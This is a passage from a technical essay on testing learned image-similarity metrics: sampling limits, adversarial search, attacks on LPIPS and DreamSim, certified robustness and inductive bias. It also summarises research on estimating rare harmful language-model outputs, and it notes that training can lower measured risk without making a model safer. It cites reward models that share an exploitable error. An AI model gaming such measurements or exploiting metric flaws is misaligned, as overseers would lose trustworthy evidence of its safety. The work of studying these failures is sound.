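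The human verdicts also have to be right. For drug trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report that found none. If judges notice only half of a metric's failures, 30,000 passes limit the noticed failures to 1 in 10,000 and all failures to 1 in 5,000. If they never notice some kind of failure, no number of passes limits how common it is. A metric that learned from hurried judges may make the same errors they do, and the test counts those shared errors as agreement.

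Judges' mistakes also count against a good metric. People disagreed so often in the LPIPS data that even an excellent metric would fail many tests that use one person's answer. Developers can keep only the pairs on which nearly everyone on a large panel agrees, but the limit then applies only to such pairs.

Finally, the pairs the metric is used on have to come from the same source as the test pairs. Developers can relax this requirement if they know how much the two sources differ.

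### Moving the limit to another source

Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the test source produces a pair $x$, and $Q(x)$ for the probability that the pair comes up in use. Suppose no pair is more than $C$ times as likely in use as in testing, so that $Q(x) \le C\,P(x)$ for every $x$. If $F$ is the set of pairs on which the metric fails, then

$$Q(F) = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x) \;\le\; C \sum_{x \in F} P(x) = C\,P(F) \;\le\; \frac{3C}{N},$$

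where the last step uses the rule of three. The number $C$ is a bound on the density ratio.

Suppose night scenes make up 1% of the test photographs and 20% of the photographs customers send in, while the mix within night and day scenes stays the same. Then $C$ is 20, and 30,000 passes limit the failure rate in use to 1 in 500. This limit allows for the worst case, in which every failure is a night scene.

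The guarantee does not cover inputs that the test source could never produce. For such a pair, $P(x)$ is zero, so no finite $C$ satisfies the condition. If 5% of customers' photographs are scans of torn prints and the test source contains none, the metric could fail on all of them and still pass every test. The best limit is then 5% plus the limit for the other photographs. A kind of pair that is possible but extremely rare in testing is almost as bad. If it turns up once in a billion test pairs and once in ten pairs in use, $C$ is at least 100 million, and 30,000 passes give no limit.

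Developers rarely know $C$. They can count night scenes because someone thought to look for them, but a bound on the density ratio has to hold for every pair, including pairs that differ in ways nobody has identified.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Selection changes the distribution of pairs even when every candidate comes from the tested distribution. Suppose a restorer produces $n$ fresh candidates for a photograph and keeps the one with the smallest distance from the original. An image can be kept only if it is among the $n$ candidates, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the chance that a single candidate is that image. The density ratio of kept images to the tested distribution is therefore at most $n$. If a single candidate is a failure with probability $p$, the kept candidate is a failure with probability at most $np$.

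After 30,000 passes, $p$ is below about 1 in 10,000.

| Candidates | Limit on the chance that the winner is a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

With 10,000 candidates, the tests no longer usefully limit the chance that at least one fails. Even if the candidates fail independently, that chance could still be $1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%.

How close the real rate comes to the limit depends on the direction of the errors. If the metric puts a good restoration too far from the original, the user usually just gets another candidate. If it puts a ruined restoration at distance zero, that restoration wins whenever it appears. If all failures are of this second kind, the winner among 100 candidates is a failure 0.995% of the time, almost exactly the limit. The reward models discussed earlier were less extreme, since using them to choose the best of 64 summaries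 still produced better summaries.

More testing can restore the limit, but showing that the winner's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 100 candidates takes 3 million passes on ordinary pairs. Testing the winners themselves takes far fewer human judgments. Developers can run the selection on 30,000 photographs, show people only the winning image for each, and apply the rule of three to those verdicts. This still needs 3 million candidates, but only 30,000 human judgments. The result holds only for that restorer, metric and number of candidates, so changing any of them requires new tests.

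A restorer that trains on the metric's gradient does not draw its images from the tested distribution, so the factor $n$ and the limit on ordinary pairs do not apply to it.

### Why most random pairs teach little

Even on the tested distribution, a metric with a low overall failure rate can fail often on a rare but important kind of pair. Suppose a collection has 1,000 equally common classes of object, and the metric should put two pictures close together when they show the same class. If developers draw both pictures at random, only about one pair in 1,000 shares a class. A metric that puts every two pictures far apart fails on all of those same-class pairs, but it is right 99.9% of the time overall and has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure.

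A sample of 30,000 random pairs would expose this metric, because about 30 of them share a class. But a less obvious defect could go undetected. Even if a metric passed on every pair, its failure rate on same-class pairs could still be as high as about 10%, although its overall failure rate would be at most 1 in 10,000. Random pairs of photographs also hardly distinguish a good metric from a bad one, because the two photographs nearly always look different and plain pixel error usually puts them far apart too. That is a good reason to compare altered copies of the same picture, as the LPIPS judges did.

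Stratified sampling divides the pairs into groups, called strata, and tests a chosen number from each. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, says the rule of three also applies within subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If developers use half of their 30,000 tests on same-class pairs and see no failures, the limits change as follows.

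| | Random pairs | Half from each stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Same-class pairs tested | about 30 | 15,000 |
| Limit for same-class pairs | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Limit for different-class pairs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Limit for all pairs, in their natural proportions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Stratifying doubles the overall limit but makes the limit for same-class pairs 500 times smaller. Each limit holds with 95% confidence on its own. For both to hold together with 95% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 3.7, which gives a limit of about 1 in 4,100.

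How to divide the tests depends on their purpose. Neyman allocation is a standard method for making the estimate of the overall failure rate as precise as possible. It gives each stratum tests in proportion to its share of all pairs times the standard deviation of its results. If the metric fails on half of same-class pairs and on 1 in 10,000 of the others, this assigns about 5% of the tests to same-class pairs, which is far more than random sampling would give them but far less than half. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models between most work on choosing test items, which aims to estimate average performance efficiently, and its own method, which uses the extra effort to find failures that a brief test missed.

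Testing by stratum can miss kinds of pairs that nobody listed. If 2% of pairs in use are of such a kind and none were sampled, they add 2 percentage points to the overall limit, however thoroughly developers test the rest.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Some uses require much lower failure rates than direct testing can establish. A developer can make $C$ finite by testing on a source that gives every possible input some probability. But if $C$ is 100 million, guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% in use requires a failure rate below $10^{-10}$ in testing. By the rule of three, establishing that would take 30 billion tests without a failure.

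Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code, and asked how often each of three small language models ranked a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so few that most of these tokens would probably never be ranked first in an ordinary random sample of that size.

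Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common and corrects for the change. Suppose the inputs that produce a token together have a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes each of them 10,000 times as likely. About 1% of draws will produce the token. Counting each of these as 1/10,000 of an occurrence recovers the original probability of one in a million.

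Wu and Hilton also tried a method that, unlike importance sampling, doesn't have to find inputs that produce the rare output. It splits the vector of numbers just before the model's output into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines each first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did worse than importance sampling but clearly better than a simple bell-curve extrapolation, which barely beat guessing the same value for every token.

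Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison and found a problem with the ranking. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined at zero, so they had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

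Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages, just as a one-in-a-million chance is the product of six one-in-ten chances. It keeps the internal states of the model that come closest to producing the token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, it was the most accurate method on two of the three models and about tied for best on the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the recombination method scored best because it tends to overestimate, which is usually the preferable error when setting a safety limit.

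Two other methods from 2026 have different restrictions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer without running the network on any inputs. Its advantage over sampling grows as the event being estimated becomes rarer, but the main results are for networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, which are much simpler than a trained metric and real photographs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed question, and can estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

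### Forecasting the worst case from ordinary samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each ordinary test comes to a failure, rather than searching for failures. For every query in a test set, they find the probability $q$ that a language model responds with some harmful output, and convert it into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each score is, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

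For example, suppose one query in 100 scores above −2, which corresponds to a 0.06% probability of a harmful output, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, or 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score. The line predicts that one query in 100,000 will score above −0.5, or 19%, though no query in the test set came near that probability.

In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, and that the linear trend continues beyond the data.

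Both assumptions can fail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. They show that this happens whenever later use contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the other kinds. They also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, once the number of inputs is large enough.

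Their remedy is to train the model itself until the forecast is accurate. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that such training can lower the measured risk without making the model safer, and they recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training.

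These methods are also harder to apply to a learned metric because no program can check whether the metric gives the right distance for a pair. A person has to judge each sample, whereas Wu and Hilton could check billions of outputs by having a computer identify the token a model ranked first. Importance sampling could still reduce the number of judgments needed if developers had a good guess about where the failures are, but they could not confirm the result with billions of further checks.

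Forecasting needs fewer judgments. Developers could have people rate 1,000 pairs, measure how far the metric is from each pair's average rating, and extend a line through the largest errors. But the largest measured errors tend to include large rating mistakes. If five people rate each pair and their ratings vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average has a standard error of about 0.45 points. Among 1,000 pairs, the metric's largest overshoot will typically be about 1.4 points even if the metric is perfect, and in that case the forecast would be based entirely on rating noise.

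## What adversarial search adds and where it stops

Random tests reveal little about failures that the test source rarely produces. Developers can also use a computer search to find pairs on which a metric is likely to fail, and ask people about only those pairs. The search has no access to the intended metric, so it needs another sign that a pair is worth judging, such as disagreement between two metrics. If two metrics give conflicting results on a pair that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

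### Maximum differentiation competition

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, built a method for comparing two metrics on this idea.

1. Take an original image and a distorted copy of it.
2. Keep the first metric's distance from the original constant, and change the copy until the second metric's distance is as large as possible. Then start again from the same copy and make the second distance as small as possible.
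3. Swap the roles, keeping the second metric constant while pushing the first to its maximum and minimum.
4. Show people each pair of images with the original, and ask which image has higher quality.

The first metric puts both images from step 2 at the same distance, so it is wrong if people clearly prefer one of them. A clear preference between the images from step 3 counts against the second metric in the same way. The better metric is the one whose equal-distance pairs people find harder to tell apart.

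Two of the Mahalanobis distances that fit the blur-only checks, $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, make a simple example. If an image differs from its original by $x$ in blur and $y$ in colour shift, its distances from the original are

$$d_1 = \sqrt{x^2+y^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{100} = \sqrt{x^2+100y^2}.$$

The images with $d_1 = 1$ form the unit circle, on which $d_{100} = \sqrt{1+99y^2}$ ranges from 1 at (1, 0), an image with only blur, to 10 at (0, 1), an image with only a colour shift. After the swap, $d_{100}$ is fixed at 10 and the images form an ellipse, on which $d_1$ ranges from 1 at (0, 1) to 10 at (10, 0).

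People therefore compare a colour shift of 1 with a blur of 1 and with a blur of 10. If they find the colour shift farther from the original than the first blur but closer than the second, both metrics are wrong. If the intended metric also has the form $\mathrm{diag}(1,c)$, the two answers imply that $c$ lies between 1 and 100, which the blur-only checks did not establish.

With two coordinates, random images would have worked too, since $d_{100}$ is above 7 on half of the circle. Search is much more useful with many coordinates. Suppose the two metrics weight all 12,288 values of a colour patch equally, except that the second gives one value a weight of 100. Random noise typically has 1/12,288 of its squared length in that value, so the second metric's distance is only about 0.4% larger than the first's. A search can still find the change for which the second distance is ten times the first.

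For real images, the search follows gradients. At each step, the program finds the pixel change that raises or lowers the second metric fastest and removes the part that would alter the first metric. It then takes a small step and corrects any drift in the first metric.

Wang and Simoncelli used this procedure to compare SSIM with mean squared pixel error. They added ten levels of noise to each of ten images and made two pairs from every noisy copy, 200 pairs in all. Five people, one of them an author, judged each pair twice. At low noise levels, they could only guess which image in a pair was better. At middle and high levels, they told apart images with equal pixel error much more easily than images with equal SSIM, so SSIM matched their judgments better.

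The experiment took only 2,000 judgments, but it doesn't settle which metric is better for every kind of image. SSIM and pixel error did equally well on the judgments collected for LPIPS. SSIM also had failures, such as assigning the same distance to an image with noticeable damage everywhere and an image with severe damage in a few places, though the second looked worse overall.

### Searching a pool of existing images

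Maximum differentiation compares only two metrics at a time, needs the gradients of both, and can produce very unnatural images. In *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, Ma, Duanmu and colleagues avoid these problems by choosing pairs from a large pool of existing images.

Every metric scores every image in the pool. The researchers then pick one metric as the "defender" and group the images that it scores nearly equally. Every other metric is an "attacker", and the images it scores highest and lowest within each group form a pair. People judge these pairs, and the roles rotate until each metric has been the defender.

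With $M$ metrics and $K$ groups, this gives $M(M-1)K$ pairs. Ma and colleagues applied the method to 16 measures of image quality, giving 240 pairs per group. Enlarging the pool requires more computing time but no more human judgments, so developers can make it as large and varied as their computing time allows.

Each metric gets one score for how well it exposes errors in other metrics and another for how well it holds up when they are used to search for its own errors. These scores can differ when a metric is accurate on most images but poor on a few unusual ones. Such a metric can expose many errors in the others, but a search using the others can easily find the images on which it fails. An average over random images could hide that weakness.

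The method can find only failures that the pool contains. A restorer trained on a metric may produce images unlike any of them.

### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, applied a similar idea to image classifiers, with no restriction to natural images. They started from random noise and adjusted it until one classifier confidently recognized one thing and a second classifier another. For example, to make classifier $A$ see a 7 and classifier $B$ see a 3, they maximized

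$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that $A$ assigns to the presence of a 7. The minimum is high only if both classifiers are confident and disagree. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75.

The first experiment compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of classifiers, and in 100 ordinary test images. A generative classifier, which models what images of each digit look like, predicted the ratings best. Most of the others learn only to assign labels. When two of those disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, which counted against both.

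On the ordinary digits alone, the order reversed, and the classifiers that learn only labels predicted people's ratings better than the generative one. The best classifier also depended on the images in a second experiment, which tested seven classifiers of small photographs. A partly generative classifier predicted the ratings of 60 people best overall, but a conventional one did best on ordinary photographs. No classifier in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's average ratings did.

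The same search would work for distances. A program could look for a restoration that is close to the original under one metric and far from it under another, and people could then judge which metric is right.

### The changes a metric treats as most and least visible

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, test one metric at a time, using very small changes to an image. For such changes, a metric with a smooth feature map $\varphi$ behaves like a Mahalanobis distance with its own matrix at each image:

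$$\lVert \varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\rVert^2 \approx \delta^\top M_x\,\delta, \qquad M_x = J^\top J,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The eigenvectors of $M_x$ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the changes that should be the most and least visible for their size. For $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, these are colour shift and blur. If that metric is right, people should notice a colour shift one tenth the size of the smallest blur they can notice.

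Berardino and colleagues computed both changes for six photographs and measured how strong each had to be before people could reliably pick out the altered photograph. Ten people took the tests for layers of VGG16, the kind of classifier that LPIPS often uses. Early layers were better than deep layers at predicting what people notice. People could often easily see the changes that the deep layers predicted would be hardest to see.

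The researchers also trained several models on the same database of human quality ratings. One was a general neural network with 436,908 parameters, which matched people less well than the early layers of VGG16. Simple models of the first stages of human vision did substantially better than either, though the most complete of them has only 12 parameters. Since the ratings were the same, the difference came from the form of the models.

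### Holding pixel error constant

In *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data*, Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025) used maximum differentiation to test a metric learned from photographs without human labels. To compare two images, the metric adds noise to both, runs a denoising network on each, and compares the network's errors over a range of noise levels. If the data are Gaussian, the metric is the Mahalanobis distance, which is based on the inverse covariance. On standard image-quality databases, it predicted human ratings about as well as metrics trained on human labels.

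The researchers added noise to a photograph until its PSNR was 10 decibels, a typical pixel error of about 32% of the full brightness range. They then altered the noisy image to minimize or maximize each metric's distance from the photograph while keeping PSNR constant. In their example images, minimizing the new metric preserved the photograph's structure and left no obvious artefacts. Minimizing DISTS and other existing metrics produced unnatural artefacts, in some cases even at 25 decibels, where the typical pixel error is about 6%.

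In the test by Ding and colleagues, the search using DISTS recovered the photograph, but it was free to reach the original itself. Holding PSNR constant rules out that solution, so this test shows which other images DISTS rates as close to the photograph. Ohayon and colleagues report their own impressions of these images, which are weaker evidence than ratings from independent viewers. They also note that the new metric is slow to compute, which limits its use as a training target.

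### Attacks on LPIPS and DreamSim

An attack can find an error in a metric without comparing it to a rival metric. It starts from a pair that people have already judged and makes a change too small for them to notice, so their judgment should still hold. If the metric's verdict changes, the metric is wrong.

Ghildyal and Liu attacked metrics on 12,227 unanimous triplets. One attack took up to 30 small steps along the metric's gradient and changed each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 4 of 255 brightness levels. Another attack changed a single pixel by any amount. The last two columns show the share of initially correct verdicts that each attack reversed.

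| Metric | Agreement before attack | Reversed by small changes | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

An attacker who targets only the pairs on which the AlexNet version agrees with people could therefore reduce that agreement from 92.4% to about 20% using small changes. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were hard to see.

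DreamSim, the metric trained on forced choices between synthetic images, is also easy to attack. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered the reference image in each triplet, limiting the Euclidean length of the change. DreamSim's agreement with human choices fell from 96.16% of triplets to 46.27% with a limit of 0.5, 16.66% with a limit of 1 and 0.93% with a limit of 2. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a change of length 2 alters each value by only about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels on average.

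A second attack slightly altered an image to increase its DreamSim distance from the original. On 500 photographs, a change of length 1 raised the average distance from 0 to about 0.6. Visibly different images can be a similar distance apart, so no single threshold would accept the altered copies and reject those images.

These attacks show that a metric can change sharply where people see no change. But they mostly raise distances, while a restorer is trained to lower them, so the attacks don't show how often a restorer would find a bad image with a low distance.

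### Training against attacks

One defence is adversarial training, which trains the metric to match the human verdict even on inputs altered to mislead it. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) retrained the channel weights of LPIPS this way. At each step, they looked for the small change to one candidate that most increased the training loss, then adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on the altered candidate.

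Before adversarial training, attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 lowered LPIPS's agreement with people most on artefacts from small neural networks, from 83.52% to 68.37%. After the training, the same kind of attack lowered agreement from 83.04% to 74.80%, a drop about half as large. Agreement on unaltered images stayed nearly the same for most kinds of distortion but fell from 74.58% to 70.94% on traditional ones such as blur and noise.

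The drops are much smaller than the reversals Ghildyal and Liu found, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the experiments used different attacks and Ghildyal and Liu kept only unanimous triplets.

### What LipSim's certificate guarantees

Adversarial training improves results against the attacks that researchers try, but a stronger attack might still succeed. LipSim comes with a certificate that covers every possible change up to a stated size. Its feature map $f$ is built to obey a Lipschitz bound with $K=1$, which makes it 1-Lipschitz, and to give every image a feature vector of length 1. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, as in DreamSim:

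$$d(x,y) = 1 - f(x)\cdot f(y).$$

If someone changes $x$ by $\delta$, the distance changes by

$$|d(x+\delta,y)-d(x,y)| = |(f(x+\delta)-f(x))\cdot f(y)| \le \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert \le \lVert\delta\rVert .$$

The first inequality holds because $f(y)$ has length 1, and the second because $f$ is 1-Lipschitz.

A similar argument protects forced-choice verdicts. Let $m$ be the difference between the distances from the reference $x$ to the candidates $x_0$ and $x_1$. No change to the reference can reverse the verdict if its length is less than

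$$R = \frac{m}{\lVert f(x_0)-f(x_1)\rVert}.$$

For example, if the distances are 0.2 and 0.5 and the candidates' feature vectors are 0.6 apart, no change shorter than 0.5 can flip the verdict.

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to copy DreamSim's features on a large set of photographs, then trained it further on human choices. It agreed with people on 85.58% of unaltered triplets, about 11 percentage points less than DreamSim. But under attacks of length 2, LipSim scored 72.20%, compared with 0.93% for DreamSim.

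For changes up to a length of about 0.42, the certificate guarantees that LipSim's verdict stays correct on only 11% to 23% of triplets, depending on a training setting. Yet even attacks of length 0.5 reduced LipSim's score only to 82.89%. Attacks give an upper limit on how many verdicts are safe, because every reversal they find is real, while the certificate gives a lower limit, because it may miss some safe verdicts.

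Neither the certificate nor a high score under attack shows that the distance is right for a pair nobody has judged. A feature map that sends every image to the same vector is 1-Lipschitz and gives every pair of images a distance of zero. No attack can change that distance, but the metric is useless. LipSim learned much of its behaviour from DreamSim, so it may also have copied some of DreamSim's mistakes, and the certificate can hold for a wrong distance as well as a right one.

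The Lipschitz bound also forces LipSim's distance to stay small when only a few pixels change, even where the intended metric would give a large distance, as with a change to the pupils in a portrait. Golan and colleagues similarly point out that a classifier can be stable under all small changes and still disagree strongly with human judgments.

The guarantee also covers only a small region around each image. A cosine distance always lies between 0 and 2, so the limit on its change has no effect once $\delta$ is longer than 2. The DreamSim attacks showed that even an invisible change to an image can be that long.

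### Random testing and search compared

| | Random testing | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | Drawn from a fixed source in their natural proportions | Chosen because a metric gives them extreme scores or metrics disagree about them |
| Failures found | Mostly common ones | Rare or common ones, if the search can reach them |
| Meaning of a failure | The metric is not always right, and failures may be common | The metric is not always right, but failures may be extremely rare |
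| Meaning of a pass | A limit on the failure rate for that source | This search found no failure from these starting points |

The rule of three can put an upper limit on the failure rate after a run of passes because the pairs are sampled at random. Adversarial search gives up random sampling to find failures with fewer human judgments. DreamSim scores 96.16% in ordinary use and 0.93% under attack, and the attack score doesn't estimate how often the metric fails on ordinary pairs. Similarly, a thousand searches that find no failures don't show that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, even on ordinary pairs.

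Which result matters more depends on how people will use the metric. If a program will use it to sort ordinary photographs that nobody has altered to affect their scores, random tests on such photographs are more relevant. If a restorer will train on it, search gives better warning of problems, because both follow the metric's gradient. Wang and Simoncelli recommend using search alongside conventional tests, which aim to cover much more of the range of images.

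### When the search is too weak

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. In the blur and colour example, suppose the program starts at (1, 0) and tries to increase $d_{100}$ while keeping $d_1$ constant. At that point, both metrics increase fastest in the direction of more blur. Once the program removes the part of the step that would change $d_1$, nothing is left, so it stays at (1, 0) and reports no disagreement. But the image at (0, 1) has the same $d_1$ and a $d_{100}$ ten times as large.

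A random starting point would solve this problem, but on real images a search can get stuck in less obvious ways. Wang and Simoncelli warn that if people can't tell a constructed pair apart, the result may be uninformative, since a better search might have found a pair with a visible difference. If people do see a clear difference, the metric has failed on that pair, even if the search was poor.

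Metrics that resist one kind of attack may be easy to fool with another. DISTS kept 79% of its correct verdicts under small changes to many pixels but only 33% when the attack changed a single pixel. SSIM was more vulnerable to the many-pixel attack than to the single-pixel one. A developer who had tried only the many-pixel attack would have thought DISTS much more robust than it is.

### Errors that rivals share

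Comparing two metrics exposes only errors on which they differ. Suppose the images in the example have a third coordinate, damage to faces, and both metrics give it zero weight. Both would then give a perfect score to a restoration whose only flaw is a ruined face. A search that holds one metric constant while raising or lowering the other changes blur and colour, but damaging a face changes neither score, so nothing directs the search toward that error.

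Real metrics share errors too. Ghildyal and Liu took 2,726 images altered to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, strengthened the alterations, and tested the images on other metrics without adapting them to those metrics. The images reversed 43% of the correct verdicts of the VGG version, 33% of those of DISTS and 12% of those of pixel error. On many of these images, several metrics would make the same mistake, so comparing the metrics would reveal no conflict. The reward models that all favoured lists similarly shared an error.

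Rivals that differ more in design or training are less likely to share errors. In the example with faces, developers could use pixel error as the rival. A search that keeps the learned metric constant and increases pixel error will change the third coordinate, because pixel error counts every change. Many of the pairs it finds may differ only in ways that people don't care about, so people have to sort through them. Even very different rivals may all be wrong about some pair in the same way.

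### Pairs that nobody can judge

When a search between rival metrics succeeds, it produces a pair they disagree on, and someone still has to judge which metric is right. The search itself needs no human judgments and produces only a few pairs, so developers can have each one judged slowly and carefully. Golan and colleagues point out that this allows more demanding standards than the usual assumption that small changes don't matter.

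But people may not agree. At high noise levels, Wang and Simoncelli's five viewers disagreed widely about which of the images with equal SSIM was better. Two of the digit classifiers can confidently assign different digits to an image that looks like noise, and people can answer that it contains no digit, so both classifiers are wrong. People have no such easy answer when judging a distance function, because it has to assign a distance to two images even when both look like noise.

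The same problem arises when the items are too complicated for people to assess, such as two long computer programs that behave differently only in rare situations. If one metric scores them as nearly identical and another scores them as very different, developers know that the metrics conflict but not which one to trust. They could use a third learned metric to decide, but they would first need evidence that it is accurate on such programs.

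## Whether inductive bias selects the intended metric

When two metrics pass every check and disagree about a pair that nobody can judge, developers may still want to trust the one their training produced. Training produces some functions in the consistent set far more often than others, and it may almost never produce the artificial bumps described earlier. If developers know that the learner's inductive bias favours functions close to the intended metric, they have a reason to trust the learned metric beyond the fact that it passed the checks.

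### Equal fit leaves the odds unchanged

Let $P(d_1)$ and $P(d_2)$ be the probabilities, before any checks, that $d_1$ or $d_2$ is the intended metric, and let $D$ be people's judgments of the checked pairs. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(d_1 \mid D)}{P(d_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid d_1)}{P(D \mid d_2)} \cdot \frac{P(d_1)}{P(d_2)} .$$

Suppose both metrics assign the same distance to every checked pair, and people's answers depend only on those distances and on chance. The judgments are then equally probable under both metrics, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought $d_1$ nine times as likely as $d_2$ before the checks should still think so after a million checks.

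The outcome of training doesn't change the odds between $d_1$ and $d_2$ either. Suppose the program produces $d_1$ in 99 runs out of 100. It receives the same labels whichever of the two is the intended metric, so it would produce $d_1$ equally often in both cases. Its tendency to produce $d_1$ therefore supports $d_1$ only if there is a separate reason to think that the functions it tends to produce are more likely to be the intended metric.

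### What gradient descent does to the unseen direction

The Mahalanobis distances $\mathrm{diag}(1,c)$, all of which fit the blur-only checks, show how arbitrary a learner's preference can be. If the images in a checked pair differ by $\delta = (t,0)^\top$, people report a distance of $|t|$. Training adjusts the matrix $M$ to reduce the squared error

$$\sum (\delta^\top M \delta - t^2)^2, \qquad\text{whose gradient is}\qquad \sum 2(\delta^\top M\delta - t^2)\begin{pmatrix} t^2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

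Only the upper left entry of the gradient can be nonzero, so plain gradient descent changes only the weight on blur. With a single pair at $t=1$ and a step size of 0.25, a blur weight that starts at 0 moves to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 on its way to 1, while $c$, the weight on colour shift, keeps its starting value. Starting from the zero matrix therefore gives $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, which ignores colour shift, and starting from the identity matrix gives $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, which weights colour shift and blur equally. If people consider a colour shift of 1 as large a change as a blur of 3, the right value of $c$ is 9, and neither starting matrix produces it.

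Other routine decisions, such as weight decay and the choice of units, also determine $c$. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so it pulls $c$ toward 0 from any starting value. If a developer records colour shift in percent instead of as a fraction, the same change has a coordinate 100 times as large, so starting from the identity matrix gives it 10,000 times the weight in the squared distance.

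In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a linear autoencoder, which turns an input $x$ into features $Ex$ and reconstructs the input as $WEx$. In the simplest case, each coordinate is multiplied by a number $e$ to make the feature and then by a number $w$ to reconstruct the input, so reconstruction is perfect when $ew=1$. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps $e^2-w^2$ at its starting value. If that value is 0, training ends at $e^2=1$, and if it is 3, training ends at $e^2 \approx 3.3$. An autoencoder for which $e^2-w^2$ starts at 0 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second therefore reconstructs every input perfectly and has the feature distance $\mathrm{diag}(1, 3.3)$. More data would not change this, though weight decay removes the dependence on the starting point. Shi and colleagues' experiments confirmed the main predictions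 for such simple models, but several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Simple functions and shortcuts

The inductive bias of deep networks does not look arbitrary. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several lines of evidence that networks with random weights compute simple Boolean functions much more often than complicated ones. A Boolean function turns a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. With seven inputs there are 128 possible lists. Only one function returns no for all of them, while about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ functions return yes for exactly half. If a random network were equally likely to return any number of yeses from 0 to 128, the always-no function would be about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ times as likely as a typical function that returns yes for half the lists.

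The preference depends on the network. The same work proves that every function becomes equally likely in the chaotic limit, where the layers scramble their input so thoroughly that similar inputs give unrelated outputs.

A preference for simplicity strongly disfavours metrics with bumps. Describing a metric with a bump at one patch requires describing the patch, which takes up to 98,304 bits (12,288 values of 8 bits each). A prior that halves the probability for every extra bit therefore gives such metrics almost no weight. But simplicity hardly distinguishes $c=0$ from $c=1$, because they are about equally easy to write down, and it can favour the wrong metric when the intended one is complicated.

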